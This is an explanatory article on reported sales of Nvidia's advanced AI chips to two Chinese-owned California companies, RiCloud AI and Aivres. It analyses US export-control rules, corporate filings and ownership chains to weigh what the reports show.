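# Chinese-owned California companies that buy Nvidia AI chips, and the limits of US export controls

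## What CBS News reported and how US chip export controls work

CBS News reported on 25 November 2026 that Nvidia, the leading designer of AI processors, sells some of its most advanced chips to at least two Chinese-owned California companies. One is RiCloud AI, a San Jose data-centre company whose parent, Yuxing InfoTech, is headquartered in Shenzhen. The other is Aivres, a server maker formerly named after its Chinese parent, Inspur. Some of the chips were then sold or leased to companies in Southeast Asia. US law restricts the export of these chips to China but does not ordinarily restrict their sale within the United States, and the US government has accused neither company of wrongdoing. In the summary line of *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips*, CBS News describes the concern as "potential access" for China.

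How much weight "potential" carries depends on the rules, and the rules depend mostly on where a chip physically goes.

### The chips and the reasons for restricting them

The chips are graphics processing units, or GPUs. Engineers first built them to draw images on a screen, which requires doing the same small calculation for many pixels at once. GPUs also suit AI training because it mostly involves multiplying large grids of numbers repeatedly.

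Manufacturers mount several GPUs, usually eight, in a server, a metal case that also holds the ordinary processors, memory, cooling and network connections they need. Nvidia's B300, one of the top models in its Blackwell generation, usually comes in servers of eight. Larger systems fill a whole rack. Tom's Hardware described 32 such racks, run by a company in Jakarta, with 72 Blackwell chips in each and about 2,300 in total. Contracts and trade records therefore tend to count servers or "computers", and a reader has to work out the number of chips.

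The US government restricts China's access to the most advanced AI chips for military and strategic reasons. The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* cites fears that the chips could help China develop weapons, surveil dissidents and overtake the United States in AI. There is some evidence for the military concern. C4ADS, a Washington nonprofit that uses public records to trace smuggling and sanctions violations, searched more than 100,000 procurement documents for the newspaper, looking for restricted chips and servers that would contain them. It found that the buyers included organisations the US government had already blacklisted for supporting China's military modernisation, as well as large state-affiliated universities and research laboratories. Procurement documents show who wanted the chips, but they are much weaker evidence of how the chips were used.

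### From the first limits to the H200

The Commerce Department imposed the first controls in October 2022. They covered only chips that reached both a threshold for computing power and a threshold for the speed of exchanging data with other chips (600 gigabytes a second). Nvidia's A100 reached both. Nvidia promptly and legally offered Chinese customers the A800, essentially the same chip with slower connections.

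A year later the department dropped the connection test and looked at computing power alone. Its yardstick, "total processing performance", multiplies the trillions of operations a chip performs each second by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers:

989 × 16 ≈ 15,800

The main threshold was 4,800, which the H100 far exceeded. The rule also covered less powerful chips, depending on their computing power per square millimetre. Chips scoring 2,400 or more were covered at a modest density, and those scoring 1,600 or more at a higher density. Nvidia then designed the H20 for the Chinese market, apparently to stay within these limits. It performs 148 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives it a score of 2,368 (148 × 16), just under 2,400. Its density was too low for the 1,600 threshold to apply.

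In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that the H20 now needed an export licence, which halted sales, but it had relented by mid-July. Fortune (2025) reported that China's internet regulator then summoned Nvidia on 31 July over suspicions that someone could track H20 chips and switch them off remotely. Nvidia denied that its chips contain any such backdoor.

In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, which has the computing power of the H100 and more memory. The Wire China (2026) described the decision as a reversal of years of policy, welcomed by Nvidia and denounced by Democrats and China hardliners. On the same day the Justice Department made public Operation Gatekeeper, a chip-smuggling case. In January 2026 a Commerce Department rule formalized the permission. It allowed case-by-case review of applications for chips with a total processing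 performance below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second, subject to conditions such as independent testing and a cap on volume. The H200 qualifies, with a processing performance of roughly 15,800 and a bandwidth of roughly 4,800 gigabytes a second, but the B300 does not, because its processing performance is above 50,000.

Nvidia may sell its advanced H200 chips to China with a licence. The CBS findings concern Blackwell hardware, which Nvidia still could not sell to China.

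### BIS, licences and the Entity List

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces these rules, which are set out in the Export Administration Regulations. A licence permits a particular transaction, with a stated item, quantity, recipient and use. For the most powerful chips, BIS starts from a presumption that it will refuse an application to ship to China.

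An item in *Nvidia*, a Tom's Hardware news listing, reported that staffing had collapsed over the past year at the office that vets AI chip exports, and that licence approvals for China had stalled as a result.

BIS also keeps the Entity List, the US trade blacklist. Suppliers need a licence to send listed organisations controlled goods, often including everyday goods that other customers could receive without one. BIS added Inspur Group to the list in March 2023, as Asia Times recounts. The list applies to organisations by name, and a subsidiary is legally separate from its parent. Kommersant's *CBS* (2026) noted that Aivres did not itself fall under the restrictions. BIS later wrote the Affiliates Rule, which extends a listing to companies at least half owned by listed companies, but that rule too concerns exports.

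### Why a sale in California is not an export

Section 734.13 of the regulations first defines an export as an actual shipment or transmission out of the United States. The definition does not mention who owns the buyer. If Nvidia delivers B300s to a warehouse in San Jose, the chips are still in the country, so there is no export to license. The same regulations treat a company incorporated in California as a "US person", whoever holds its shares.

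Under the "deemed export" rule, giving controlled technology or source code to a foreign national in California counts as exporting it to that person's home country. The rule covers know-how such as design files, manufacturing processes and code. A finished GPU is neither technology nor source code under the regulations, so handing one to a Chinese executive in San Jose is not a deemed export.

Inside the United States, Nvidia may sell to nearly anyone, and no list of approved domestic customers exists. The summary published with *Two Californian Nvidia AI chip customers are really Chinese-owned* (Haslam, 2026, Tom's Hardware) incorrectly states that Nvidia may sell only to specific companies.

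General Prohibition Ten of the US export regulations can apply even to sales within the United States. It forbids anyone to sell, finance, store or transport an item while knowing that an export violation involving it has occurred or is about to occur. Knowledge includes awareness of a high probability, and the authorities may infer it from conscious disregard of the facts. A seller who has good reason to think that a domestic buyer will smuggle the goods therefore cannot use the buyer's US address as a defense, so Nvidia's checks on its customers matter legally as well as for its reputation.

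Once a server leaves the country, the position changes completely:

- Shipping it from California to Malaysia is an export.
- Shipping it onward from Malaysia to China is a reexport.
- Handing it to a different user inside Malaysia is an in-country transfer.

BIS can require a licence for any of these, even years after the original sale, because hardware exported from the United States remains subject to the regulations wherever it is. This applies whether the foreign customer buys or leases the server. Whoever sends the goods abroad is primarily responsible for obtaining the licence. After a domestic sale, that is normally the buyer, and Nvidia is no longer part of the transaction, at least on paper.

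Under the 2023 rule, whether a shipment needed a licence depended partly on its destination. Shipments to China and several dozen other countries, including Vietnam and Cambodia, needed one, but shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand did not. So a server maker could send Blackwell machines to an independent Malaysian company without applying to BIS for a licence, as long as it had no reason to expect a prohibited use or re-export. The main exception was the headquarters test, which requires a licence for a recipient abroad whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China. A Chinese-owned company in Kuala Lumpur therefore needed a licence to receive a chip that a Chinese-owned company in San Jose could buy without one. In November 2026 the Commerce Department tightened the rules again, this time for data centres abroad that rent chips to Chinese companies.

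Factories in Taiwan make most of Nvidia's chips, so a server bought by a California company may never pass through California. If a San Jose company orders servers and the manufacturer ships them directly from Taiwan to Malaysia, the sale is not domestic, regardless of how the invoice looks. US export controls still apply to those servers because they are made with American technology. A company filing that names a California buyer therefore shows who bought the chips, but not where they went.

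Prosecutions also target unlicensed exports. Bloomberg's *US Charges Chinese Nationals With Nvidia Chips Export Breach* (2025) covered the arrest of two people accused of using a company in El Monte, California, to ship AI chips worth tens of millions of dollars, including H100s, to China without a licence. The alleged crime did not include buying the chips in California.

### Nvidia's partner programme

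Both companies in the CBS report belong to Nvidia's partner programme, which admits companies in categories based on what they do. "Compute" partners build or sell servers, and "cloud" partners run data centres and rent out the chips inside them. Each category has a "preferred" level and a higher "elite" level. RiCloud AI is a preferred cloud partner, and Aivres is an elite compute partner.

Accounts differ on what a preferred partner gets. Deutscher (2026), in *Report sheds light on China ties of some US-based Nvidia partners*, wrote that the status lets a company buy Nvidia's high-end GPUs and gives it access to Nvidia's software and technical support. ChinaTechNews.com's *based firms with Chinese owners buying advanced Nvidia's most advanced chips* (2026), the fuller retelling of the CBS article, instead describes priority access to chips, plus the same software and support. The second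 description is more plausible, because many companies outside the programme buy high-end Nvidia hardware from server makers and resellers. Priority access is still very valuable during a shortage.

Nvidia partner status is a commercial title, not an export licence, and it does not imply any government review. A company does not need a long record in computing to hold it. SWI Group's *SWI 成为 NVIDIA Cloud Partner (NCP)* (2026) announced that an Amsterdam-listed investment company with power-generating capacity in Europe and America had joined the cloud programme as a preferred partner. The Wire China compared the list of Nvidia's partners in China with Chinese procurement records and counted the contracts they had won from organisations on the Entity List, subsidiaries of sanctioned defence contractors, and buyers whose names the official data concealed. Partner status shows that Nvidia wants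 a company's business, but not what Nvidia checked before granting it.

### How CBS News worked, and what Nvidia replied

CBS News drew on court records, dozens of corporate filings and an examination of Nvidia's business relationships going back to 2023, according to ChinaTechNews.com. C4ADS examined the filings and other ownership records at CBS's request. The investigation also covered a reseller called Topmost, which Deutscher described as reportedly linked to a California businessman under indictment on smuggling charges.

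This method works well for establishing ownership, because companies listed on a stock exchange must disclose their subsidiaries and large contracts. Yuxing InfoTech is listed in Hong Kong, where a misstatement has consequences, so the ownership findings are well supported, especially for RiCloud AI. The method is less suited to finding out where a server is today or who logs in to it. For the shipments to Southeast Asia, CBS relied on an earlier New York Times analysis of trade records. According to that analysis, Aivres exported at least $5.6 billion of technology to the region between April 2024 and February 2026, including about $3 billion of computers with Blackwell chips. Trade records list a consignee and a declared value, but they don't track goods after the first delivery.

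Experts told CBS that "labyrinthine chains of custody" (quoted in Hindustan Times' *Nvidia sells advanced AI chips to US firms owned by Chinese companies*, 2026) made it harder to determine how many of the most sensitive chips had gone to China. National security and trade specialists also told CBS that they regard Megaspeed, a Singapore company on the US trade blacklist, as only one part of a wider problem. Mishel Kondi, a senior analyst at C4ADS, called the findings "a wake-up call for accountability" and urged properly funded enforcement and for technology companies to map their own exposure. Kondi did not allege that either buyer had broken the law.

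CBS asked Nvidia what background checks it had made before giving RiCloud AI its status, but Nvidia did not respond. This is weak evidence either way, since companies under political pressure often decline to discuss individual customers. That pressure has since grown. On 1 December, International Business Times' *Nvidia Overlooked Chip Smuggling Warnings as CEO's China Ties Deepened, Report Claims* (2026) covered an investigation into alleged gaps in Nvidia's customer checks, while lawmakers were examining the company's export controls and leadership. CNA's *Nvidia admits control failures as Trump defends Jensen Huang* (2026) followed a few days later. Its summary describes senior managers who set a poor tone and did not report personal relationships as company policy requires. The admission therefore concerns internal controls and does not address chips sold to RiCloud AI or Aivres.

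### "Chinese-owned" and "workaround"

As the story spread, the headlines made stronger claims. CBS wrote that two companies were buying the chips and were "actually Chinese-owned". Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026) stayed close to that. Kommersant wrote in its headline that China itself controlled two Nvidia partners, though its article describes control by Chinese firms. Haslam's headline made the strongest claim: "companies used as workaround for government export controls".

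Calling these companies a "workaround" implies that somebody set them up or used them to get what the controls would otherwise deny. The CBS findings are consistent with that, but they are equally consistent with a Chinese investor entering the American data-centre business because it is profitable, and a server maker selling to whoever in Asia places orders. Deciding between these explanations would require evidence of intent, or at least evidence that Chinese users ended up with the computing power and that the California companies meant them to. Intent also matters legally, because the regulations separately prohibit any transaction made with intent to evade them.

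The stronger wording predates the CBS report. In September 2026 an incident monitor run by the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, carried an entry titled *Chinese Tech Giant Circumvents U.S. AI Chip Export Controls via U.S. Subsidiary* (2026). The entry calls the Aivres trade a loophole and mentions federal investigations, which are not accusations. An AI system generated the summary, and the OECD warns that it does not represent the organisation's official views, so the word "circumvents" should carry little weight.

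News outlets had similarly given conflicting accounts of the racks in Jakarta a year earlier. A Wall Street Journal investigation had traced the racks from Nvidia to Aivres and then to an Indonesian company whose customer was INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up. PC Gamer reported that the chips had reached China. Tom's Hardware reported that they were operating in Indonesia, that INF Tech was accessing them from outside the country, and that lawyers considered the arrangement completely legal. If Tom's Hardware is right, none of the chips entered China.

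Reports differ on who owns Aivres, so calling it "Chinese-owned" needs some care. CBS treats Inspur as its parent. PC Gamer, citing the Journal, wrote of a one-third stake in Aivres's parent company, and Tom's Hardware mentioned claims that Inspur owns part of Aivres. Asia Times quoted a commentator who said Aivres is no longer a subsidiary of Inspur's listed company. No similar dispute has surfaced about RiCloud AI.

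### The $20 billion in sales to China

CBS also reported that Nvidia had nearly $20 billion in sales to China last year. That figure is much less alarming than it looks beside a story about restricted chips, because Nvidia may sell China graphics cards for personal computers and lower-powered server chips without special licences. For part of 2025 it could also sell the H20, which brought in $4.6 billion in a single quarter before the April licence requirement. The figure comes from revenue that Nvidia declares, and smuggled chips would appear in its accounts under whichever country the first buyer gave.

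In its annual report for fiscal 2025, which ended in January 2025, Nvidia reported $17.1 billion in revenue from China, including Hong Kong. "Nearly $20 billion" is too high for that year and presumably refers to fiscal 2026, which ended in January 2026. The 2025 report assigned revenue to countries by the customer's billing location, not by where products were delivered. Customers billed in Singapore accounted for 18% of revenue that year, but shipments to Singapore accounted for less than 2%, because companies invoice centrally there and take delivery elsewhere.

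Nvidia's total for China could differ depending on whether sales are counted by billing address or by the customer's headquarters. A sale to RiCloud AI in San Jose is American revenue by billing address, but it could count as Chinese by headquarters if Nvidia used the location of the parent company in Shenzhen. Nvidia's public filings treat these transactions as sales to a US company, according to ChinaTechNews.com. Press accounts of the CBS article give the $20 billion figure without its basis, so it may or may not include sales to American subsidiaries of Chinese groups. Neither method would measure how many Blackwell chips are in China or how many Chinese companies use them from abroad.

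## RiCloud AI, the San Jose company owned by Yuxing InfoTech

Yuxing InfoTech Investment Holdings, the parent of RiCloud AI Inc., is a small company whose main product is the television set-top box. It publishes accounts twice a year, which outsiders can use to check several claims about RiCloud AI, including how much Nvidia hardware it could have bought.

### Who owns RiCloud AI

Yuxing's filings nearly confirm the ownership that CBS News reported. In 2022, Yuxing identified RiCloud Corp., an American company with a similar name, as a wholly owned subsidiary. Yuxing's *2025 Annual Report* still lists RiCloud Corp. as wholly owned, but the list does not include RiCloud AI Inc. It gives RiCloud Corp.'s business as data centres and its issued capital as one dollar, made up of 100 one-cent shares.

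RiCloud AI's absence from the list is weak evidence against the CBS finding, because the list covers only the subsidiaries that mattered most to the group's results, assets or liabilities. Yuxing could have left out a company that was new or had done little business. The accounts and business review in Yuxing InfoTech's *2026 Interim Report* (2026) do not mention RiCloud AI either. RiCloud AI may be a subsidiary of RiCloud Corp. or a sister company under another part of the group. The shared name and city fit both arrangements, and neither report gives the size of Yuxing's stake or the companies through which it is held.

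Yuxing is a Bermuda company whose shares have traded since 2000 on GEM, the Hong Kong exchange's market for small and mid-sized companies. It has just over 70 full-time employees and offices in Hong Kong, Shenzhen, Beijing, Zhongshan and San Jose. CBS gives Shenzhen as the headquarters, but Hong Kong comes first in the company's list of offices, which doesn't identify a headquarters.

The largest shareholder is a holding company called Unicorn Resources, with 29.80%. Yuxing's chief executive, Cong Yu, owns 55% of Unicorn, and Zhu Weisha, a paid consultant to Yuxing, owns the other 45%. Hong Kong's disclosure rules attribute the whole 29.80% to each of them, which can give the impression of two separate stakes. Multiplying through gives their economic interests:

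- Cong: 55% × 29.80% ≈ 16.4%
- Zhu: 45% × 29.80% ≈ 13.4%, plus 0.76% held directly, or about 14.2%

Honbridge Holdings, a Hong Kong-listed mining and battery company, owns another 14.14%. The disclosure rules attribute that stake to Li Shufu, the founder of the carmaker Geely, who controls Honbridge's largest shareholder. Li's economic share of Yuxing through these holdings is only about 4%.

Investors outside these groups and the board own more than half of Yuxing's shares. "Chinese-owned" is still a fair description, because Chinese businesspeople run Yuxing and hold the largest stakes. The major shareholders that Yuxing InfoTech disclosed include no government body.

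### Set-top boxes, a data centre and cryptocurrency

Yuxing's revenue fell from HK$189.0 million in 2024 to HK$68.8 million in 2025 (about $8.8 million at the company's rate of HK$7.8 to the US dollar). Set-top box sales fell by about two-thirds to HK$46.1 million, as viewers moved to smart televisions and streaming services. Data centres brought in the other HK$22.7 million. Yuxing lost HK$64.2 million in 2025 and about HK$700 million ($90 million) over five years. It ended 2025 with HK$35.5 million ($4.6 million) in cash.

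Revenue continued to fall in the first half of 2026, to HK$16.5 million, down 63% from a year earlier. By 30 June cash had fallen to HK$19.0 million ($2.4 million).

On paper, Yuxing has net assets of about HK$1.5 billion, much more than its cash. The data centre at 6580 Via Del Oro in San Jose accounts for more than half of that. In May 2023 Yuxing agreed to sell the building for $110 million to a buyer it described only as an independent third party, and leased it to that buyer until the sale could close. The buyer paid no rent from February 2025, under terms that deferred the payments until completion and waived them if the sale failed. The agreement lapsed in March 2026.

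Yuxing's US revenue for the first half of 2025 was HK$3.3 million, presumably January's rent. At that rate, the waiver cost the group roughly HK$45 million, more than all the cash it held at the end of 2025. The failed sale barely affected the building's value in the accounts. Yuxing recorded it at HK$850.2 million, almost exactly the agreed price, when it stopped classifying it as held for sale. The company attributed most of its later property losses to industrial buildings in China.

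Yuxing InfoTech is still trying to sell. It reported approaching cloud companies and operators that rent out data-centre space, and it received HK$11.7 million ($1.5 million) from potential buyers for exclusivity. Its regional breakdown lists that payment under mainland China, although the building is in California. The payment may have come from a Chinese bidder or been booked through a Chinese subsidiary.

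Meanwhile Yuxing did not renew its lease on data-centre facilities in Hong Kong, and wrote down HK$10.1 million of equipment as a result. RiCloud AI therefore appeared as an Nvidia cloud partner while its parent was leaving the data-centre business, or at least trying to sell its main data-centre property. In his statement in the annual report, the chairman, Li Qiang, discussed AI as a source of demand for data centres and called the sale of the American one a strategic priority, but did not mention a plan to rent out Nvidia chips.

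Cryptocurrency is the group's other technology business. In 2025 Yuxing made HK$20.0 million from selling bitcoin and ether, and by June 2026 it had also sold its holdings of Tether, a digital token meant to stay worth one US dollar. In 2024 it wrote off its mining machines, the specialised computers that earn new coins. It has paid deposits of about HK$219 million to a Shenzhen supplier for machines to resell. The supplier now has until December 2026 to deliver most of them and must refund part of the money. Yuxing holds a HK$127 million bond from the supplier as partial protection.

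Yuxing's lending has done no better. It has made provisions against HK$219 million of the HK$250 million that outside borrowers owe it. None of this shows misconduct involving AI chips, but a supplier or lender considering a large order from RiCloud AI would have had good reason to ask who was paying for it.

### The chief executive's military college degree

CBS drew attention to the backgrounds of Yuxing's leaders. Cong Yu, chief executive since March 2021, graduated from what the annual report calls "The People's Liberation Army (Navy) Command College". Yuxing says Cong has a "professional undergraduate degree" in "National Defense Mobilization and National Defense Education". In China, defence mobilisation means preparing civilian workers, transport and industry for war, and defence education means teaching the public about military matters.

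The degree shows that Cong studied defence subjects at a navy institution. It does not establish that Cong served as an officer, has any current connection with the navy, or has given the military access to chips. The biography gives no dates, rank or posting, and the rest of it concerns investment funds, pharmaceuticals and Chinese medicine. Cong also indirectly owns 43.29% of a Tibetan hospital company that rents a factory from Yuxing. Nvidia would have had reason to ask about the degree in a background check, but the degree is very weak evidence of where any chips went.

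The point about the chairman is even weaker. Deutscher wrote that Yuxing's chair used to work at a Chinese technology firm that came under national security scrutiny in Australia, but did not name the firm or give the outcome. Li's official biography mentions no Australian inquiry. It lists Li as president of Beijing Daily Technologies from 2011 and as a director of Trunkbow International, which left Nasdaq in 2014.

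### Ten weeks to partner status

RiCloud AI reportedly became an Nvidia partner about ten weeks after it was incorporated. Yuxing's two reports do not date either event, so they cannot confirm the interval. They are consistent with RiCloud AI being a very new business, since it is missing from the list of main subsidiaries at the end of 2025, and the part of the group that includes cloud computing services had no revenue in the first half of 2026.

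If the ten-week interval is right, RiCloud AI had too little time to build a trading record that Nvidia could have relied on. Nvidia may instead have looked at RiCloud Corp. and the San Jose building, which would be a more reasonable basis for admitting a cloud company. But a check of the parent's published accounts would have shown falling revenue, little cash and an American data centre that was up for sale.

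### The proposed lease to a whisky importer

In January 2026 RiCloud AI and Agencia Comercial Spirits, a Taiwanese whisky importer, signed a letter of intent for Agencia to lease about 300 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips for $120 million, or about $400,000 a server. At eight chips each, the servers would hold about 2,400 chips, at about $50,000 a chip. The letter provided for a $3.5 million deposit, just under 3% of the total.

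The letter set out terms the two companies hoped to agree on, but it was nonbinding, so neither was obliged to go ahead. Some later coverage did not make this clear. Deutscher wrote that RiCloud AI "recently signed a $120 million deal" with the whisky company. The amount and the parties match the January letter, so this deal is probably the one outlined there.

Neither company appeared to have enough money of its own to carry out the plan. Agencia made a profit of $609,000 last year, according to Deutscher, so the lease would have cost nearly 200 times its annual profit. The table compares the proposal with both companies' resources, converting each sum into servers at $400,000 each.

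| | US$ million | Equivalent in servers |
|---|---:|---:|
| Proposed lease | 120 | 300 |
| Agreed price of the San Jose data centre (sale lapsed) | 110 | 275 |
| Yuxing's revenue, 2025 | 8.8 | 22 |
| Yuxing's cash, 31 December 2025 | 4.6 | 11 |
| Yuxing's cash, 30 June 2026 | 2.4 | 6 |
| Agencia's profit last year | 0.6 | 1.5 |

Agencia would have paid $400,000 per server. RiCloud AI's cost could have been higher or lower, but the gap is far too large for that to matter. Even if Yuxing had sold all its bitcoin, listed shares and money-market funds at their June book values and added its cash, it would have had about $12 million, enough for roughly 30 servers at $400,000 each.

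Somebody else would have had to provide most of the money. A bank or leasing company could have bought the servers, or a customer of Agencia's could have paid in advance. The sale of the San Jose building was still pending in January and would have covered most of the cost, although nothing in Yuxing's reports connects the two transactions. Both companies may also have been announcing only an ambition, with no financier or customer lined up.

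RiCloud AI would also have needed somewhere to put the 300 servers. When the companies signed the letter, the San Jose data centre was still leased to its intended buyer. RiCloud AI could not have installed the servers there without that tenant's cooperation, so the plan presumably involved another site.

### Whether a lease followed

Yuxing's accounts show no sign of a lease up to 30 June 2026. They do not name RiCloud AI, but consolidated accounts combine the figures of a parent and every company it controls. If Yuxing controls RiCloud AI, as CBS found, any servers RiCloud AI had bought should be included in the totals.

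Yuxing InfoTech spent HK$180,000 (about $23,000) on property, plant and equipment in the first half of 2026, less than half the price of a single chip under the proposed lease. At the end of June, it held HK$53.2 million of such assets and HK$10.6 million of inventories. If all of these had been B300 servers, there would have been about 20, but the actual number must be lower because the company also owns set-top boxes.

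If RiCloud AI had resold servers quickly rather than holding them, the sales would have appeared as revenue. The group sold HK$6.7 million ($0.9 million) of goods in the half-year, all from the set-top box division. It reported no revenue from the United States or from cloud services. It also reported no capital commitments (contracts to buy major assets) and no plans for material investments.

Yuxing's other disclosures also suggest that the $120 million deal was a nonbinding letter rather than a binding lease. The company published separate announcements when it sold a few million dollars of Tether and when it renewed the lease on a factory in Sichuan. It would be odd for it not to disclose a binding lease worth more than 13 times its annual revenue.

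The accounts do not show whether Agencia paid the deposit of $3.5 million, or HK$27.3 million. Contract liabilities, which usually include money that customers pay in advance, totalled only HK$22.7 million at the end of June. However, payables that Yuxing did not itemise rose by about HK$25 million during the half-year, to roughly HK$41 million, and a refundable deposit could be among them. Yuxing attributed the overall rise in payables to daily operations.

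Yuxing's board approved these accounts on 18 August, so they do not rule out a lease or a large purchase after June. CBS published in late November and may have had evidence of more recent purchases. But the accounts suggest that, up to June, RiCloud AI could have bought at most a small number of Nvidia's best chips.

AIAIAI.FYI's *CBS News finds Nvidia sells top AI chips to two Chinese-owned California* (2026) says CBS reported that the two companies' chips "were leased or sold on" to Southeast Asia. Aivres accounts for the known sales. The only lease in Deutscher's account is between RiCloud AI and Agencia. If CBS meant that lease, the evidence so far shows only that it was proposed, not that any chips moved.

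Deutscher's article includes no response from RiCloud AI, Yuxing or Agencia. The closest thing to a company position is a standard passage in both of Yuxing's reports, where Yuxing says the group complied with the laws of China, Hong Kong and the United States in all material respects. Yuxing wrote the passage before the CBS investigation appeared, and it does not address Nvidia chips.

### Agencia's contract and Indonesian data centre

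Agencia continued its move from whisky into computing with a $374.4 million cloud contract in May 2026 and a data centre in Indonesia in July. The sequence suggests that RiCloud AI may have supplied the servers for the contract, to be housed in the Indonesian data centre.

Yuxing's accounts do not support the first part of that story, at least for servers supplied by the end of June. The group did not have 300 B300 servers when Agencia's cloud contract arrived in May, and it had not committed to buying them by the end of June. Agencia could have obtained hardware from another supplier, or the contract could have depended on servers that nobody had yet bought. The amounts do not link the two transactions either. The May contract is about three times the size of the January proposal, but a cloud contract can include power, cooling, network connections and staff for several years, so dividing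 it by $400,000 would not show how many servers it covers.

Establishing a link would require more specific evidence, such as a signed lease, a shipping record from RiCloud AI to Indonesia, or matching serial numbers. Yuxing's published accounts contain none of these.

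## Aivres, the California server maker formerly named Inspur

Aivres Systems, the other California company in the CBS report, assembles AI servers and lists a San Jose address on its customs paperwork. It was named Inspur Systems until 2023. Reporters have found records covering billions of dollars of its exports, whereas no known shipping record connects RiCloud AI to an Nvidia chip abroad.

### What a server maker does

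Nvidia supplies many of its most powerful GPUs on boards of eight, which cannot run by themselves. A server maker such as Aivres, Dell or Supermicro designs a machine around the board, adds the other parts, tests the result and repairs it if it fails. Racks of 72 chips take more work, including plumbing for liquid coolant and the dense cabling that lets the chips operate together.

One server design can often hold several kinds of chip. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese Nvidia cloud partner procured 300 servers with banned AI GPUs* describes two models that Sharetronic, a Chinese data-centre supplier, sold to a Shenzhen subsidiary in 2025. The Supermicro model takes eight H100s or H200s, while the Dell model takes chips from Nvidia, AMD or Intel. Bloomberg, which reported the sale, could not tell which chips the servers contained. A model number on a contract or customs form may therefore not show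 how powerful the chips inside are.

Server makers also find the customers. Aivres buys chips from Nvidia and sells finished servers to data centre operators. If the operator is abroad, Aivres is normally the exporter, and it is likely to know far more than Nvidia about who will use the servers.

Nvidia has continued to treat Aivres as an established supplier. In May 2026 it named Aivres among more than 20 companies in full production of servers with its next generation of AI technology, according to *美國禁令爆大漏洞！中企「換招牌、繞道」拿到輝達AI晶片* (2026), an article in Taiwan's Liberty Times (自由時報). The article, published in September, says Aivres had held Nvidia's "elite" status, whereas Kommersant wrote in November that Aivres still had the top level. Aivres also sells servers with AMD chips.

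### From Inspur Systems to Aivres

Inspur Group is China's largest server maker and was a major customer of Nvidia, Intel and AMD. Its American business, Inspur Systems, operated from Silicon Valley. When BIS put the group on the Entity List in March 2023, the US government accused Inspur of trying to acquire American technology to build supercomputers for the Chinese military, The New York Times reported.

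About two months later, Inspur Systems became Aivres Systems, according to a March 2025 Wall Street Journal article excerpted on the blog Law in Action. New York Times reporters later found that the sign at the Silicon Valley office had changed too. The business apparently changed little. *How blacklisted Chinese firm gained access to America's latest AI chip tech*, an agency summary of the Times's findings published by Eastern Mirror, describes the subsidiary as continuing its parent's work and helping to build a global network that supplies computing power to China's AI industry.

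The new name did not change the company's legal position, because the listing had never covered the American subsidiary. But a new name can help in practice, because suppliers and banks check customers against the Entity List with software that looks for matching names. "Inspur Systems" would probably have set off an alert that "Aivres Systems" did not. The timing is good evidence that the listing prompted the change, but weaker evidence that the company intended to evade controls, since companies also drop damaged brands for ordinary commercial reasons.

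In March 2025 BIS added six more Inspur companies to the list. Asia Times wrote that Aivres was not one of them. The excerpt on Law in Action reads as if it was, but the excerpt has an ellipsis at that point, and the missing words probably changed the meaning.

BIS almost certainly knew of the company, since the Journal reported that same month that Aivres was advertising Blackwell servers on its website and that Nvidia had named it as a maker of them. A listing, though, would not by itself have stopped Nvidia from delivering chips in San Jose. The more natural way to bar Aivres from taking part in exports would be a denial order, which BIS has not announced.

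### Who owns Aivres

Press accounts describe the ownership of Aivres in at least three ways: Inspur owns it, Inspur owns 33% of it, or a Chinese state company called China Greatwall owns all of it. The first two accounts are easier to reconcile than they seem.

Inspur Electronic Information Industry, the group's Shenzhen-listed server company, now uses the English name IEIT Systems. The company's August 2023 interim report described Aivres as its wholly owned US distribution unit, according to Asia Times. The Journal's March 2025 article, citing corporate records, also described Aivres as wholly owned by Inspur Electronic, and said Inspur Group held one-third of Inspur Electronic.

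The Journal returned to Aivres in November 2025. Asia Times summarised that later article as reporting a 33% Inspur stake in Aivres, but PC Gamer's *A Wall Street Journal investigation claims to have tracked how 2,300 Nvidia* put the one-third stake a level higher, in Aivres's parent company. That matches the March description. The 33% is therefore most likely Inspur Group's indirect economic share:

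100% of Aivres × 33% of its parent ≈ 33%

On this reading, one Chinese company owns all of Aivres, so there is no unnamed investor with a two-thirds stake. Shareholders on the Shenzhen exchange own two-thirds of that Chinese company.

A one-third stake can be enough to control a listed company when the other shareholders are scattered. In its annual report, *2023 年年度报告全文* (2024), Inspur Electronic (浪潮电子信息产业股份有限公司) describes itself as having a parent company, which did not change during 2023. It also lists dozens of "sister companies", most with Inspur in their names. CBS can reasonably call Inspur the parent of Aivres even if the Journal's 33% figure is accurate.

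It is less clear whether this chain of ownership lasted through 2023. Asia Times reported that the annual report, published in April 2024, no longer mentioned Aivres or the American operations. A columnist on Eastmoney, a Chinese financial website, concluded that Aivres had become a sister company of Inspur Electronic, still within the wider group but no longer under the listed company. The Journal's later articles suggest that Aivres remained under the listed company, though they may have relied on older records.

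The annual report gives the columnist little support. Its notes on dealings with related companies include a line for unnamed "other overseas sister companies", which could include Aivres. But the line also has figures for 2022, when Aivres was still a subsidiary, so it was not created just for Aivres. The amounts are also small. Inspur Electronic's sales to these companies fell from 58.6 million yuan in 2022 to 8.0 million yuan (a little over $1 million) in 2023, and its purchases from them fell from 26.6 million yuan to nothing. If Aivres did move into this group during 2023, it did almost no business with its former parent after the move.

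The absence of Aivres's name is not strong evidence of a sale either. One table names four important subsidiaries, which account for 973 million of the 2,595 million yuan that Inspur Electronic had invested in subsidiaries. More than 60% of the money was therefore in companies that the table does not name. The report also identifies two counterparties only as "Company A" and "Company B". It records a gain of 115.8 million yuan from selling shareholdings, which might reflect a sale of Aivres, but could also have come from Inspur Electronic's sale of most of its stake in another company, Donggang, that year.

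The weakest claim is that China Greatwall, which belongs to China's central government, now fully controls Aivres. Some Chinese commentators have said so, but Asia Times found that they cited no official announcement. China Greatwall's shares trade in Shenzhen, and a listed company could hardly buy a business with billions of dollars in exports without announcing it. If the claim were true, Aivres would have closer ties to the Chinese state than it does under Inspur, but a weaker connection to the Entity List, because China Greatwall is not on it.

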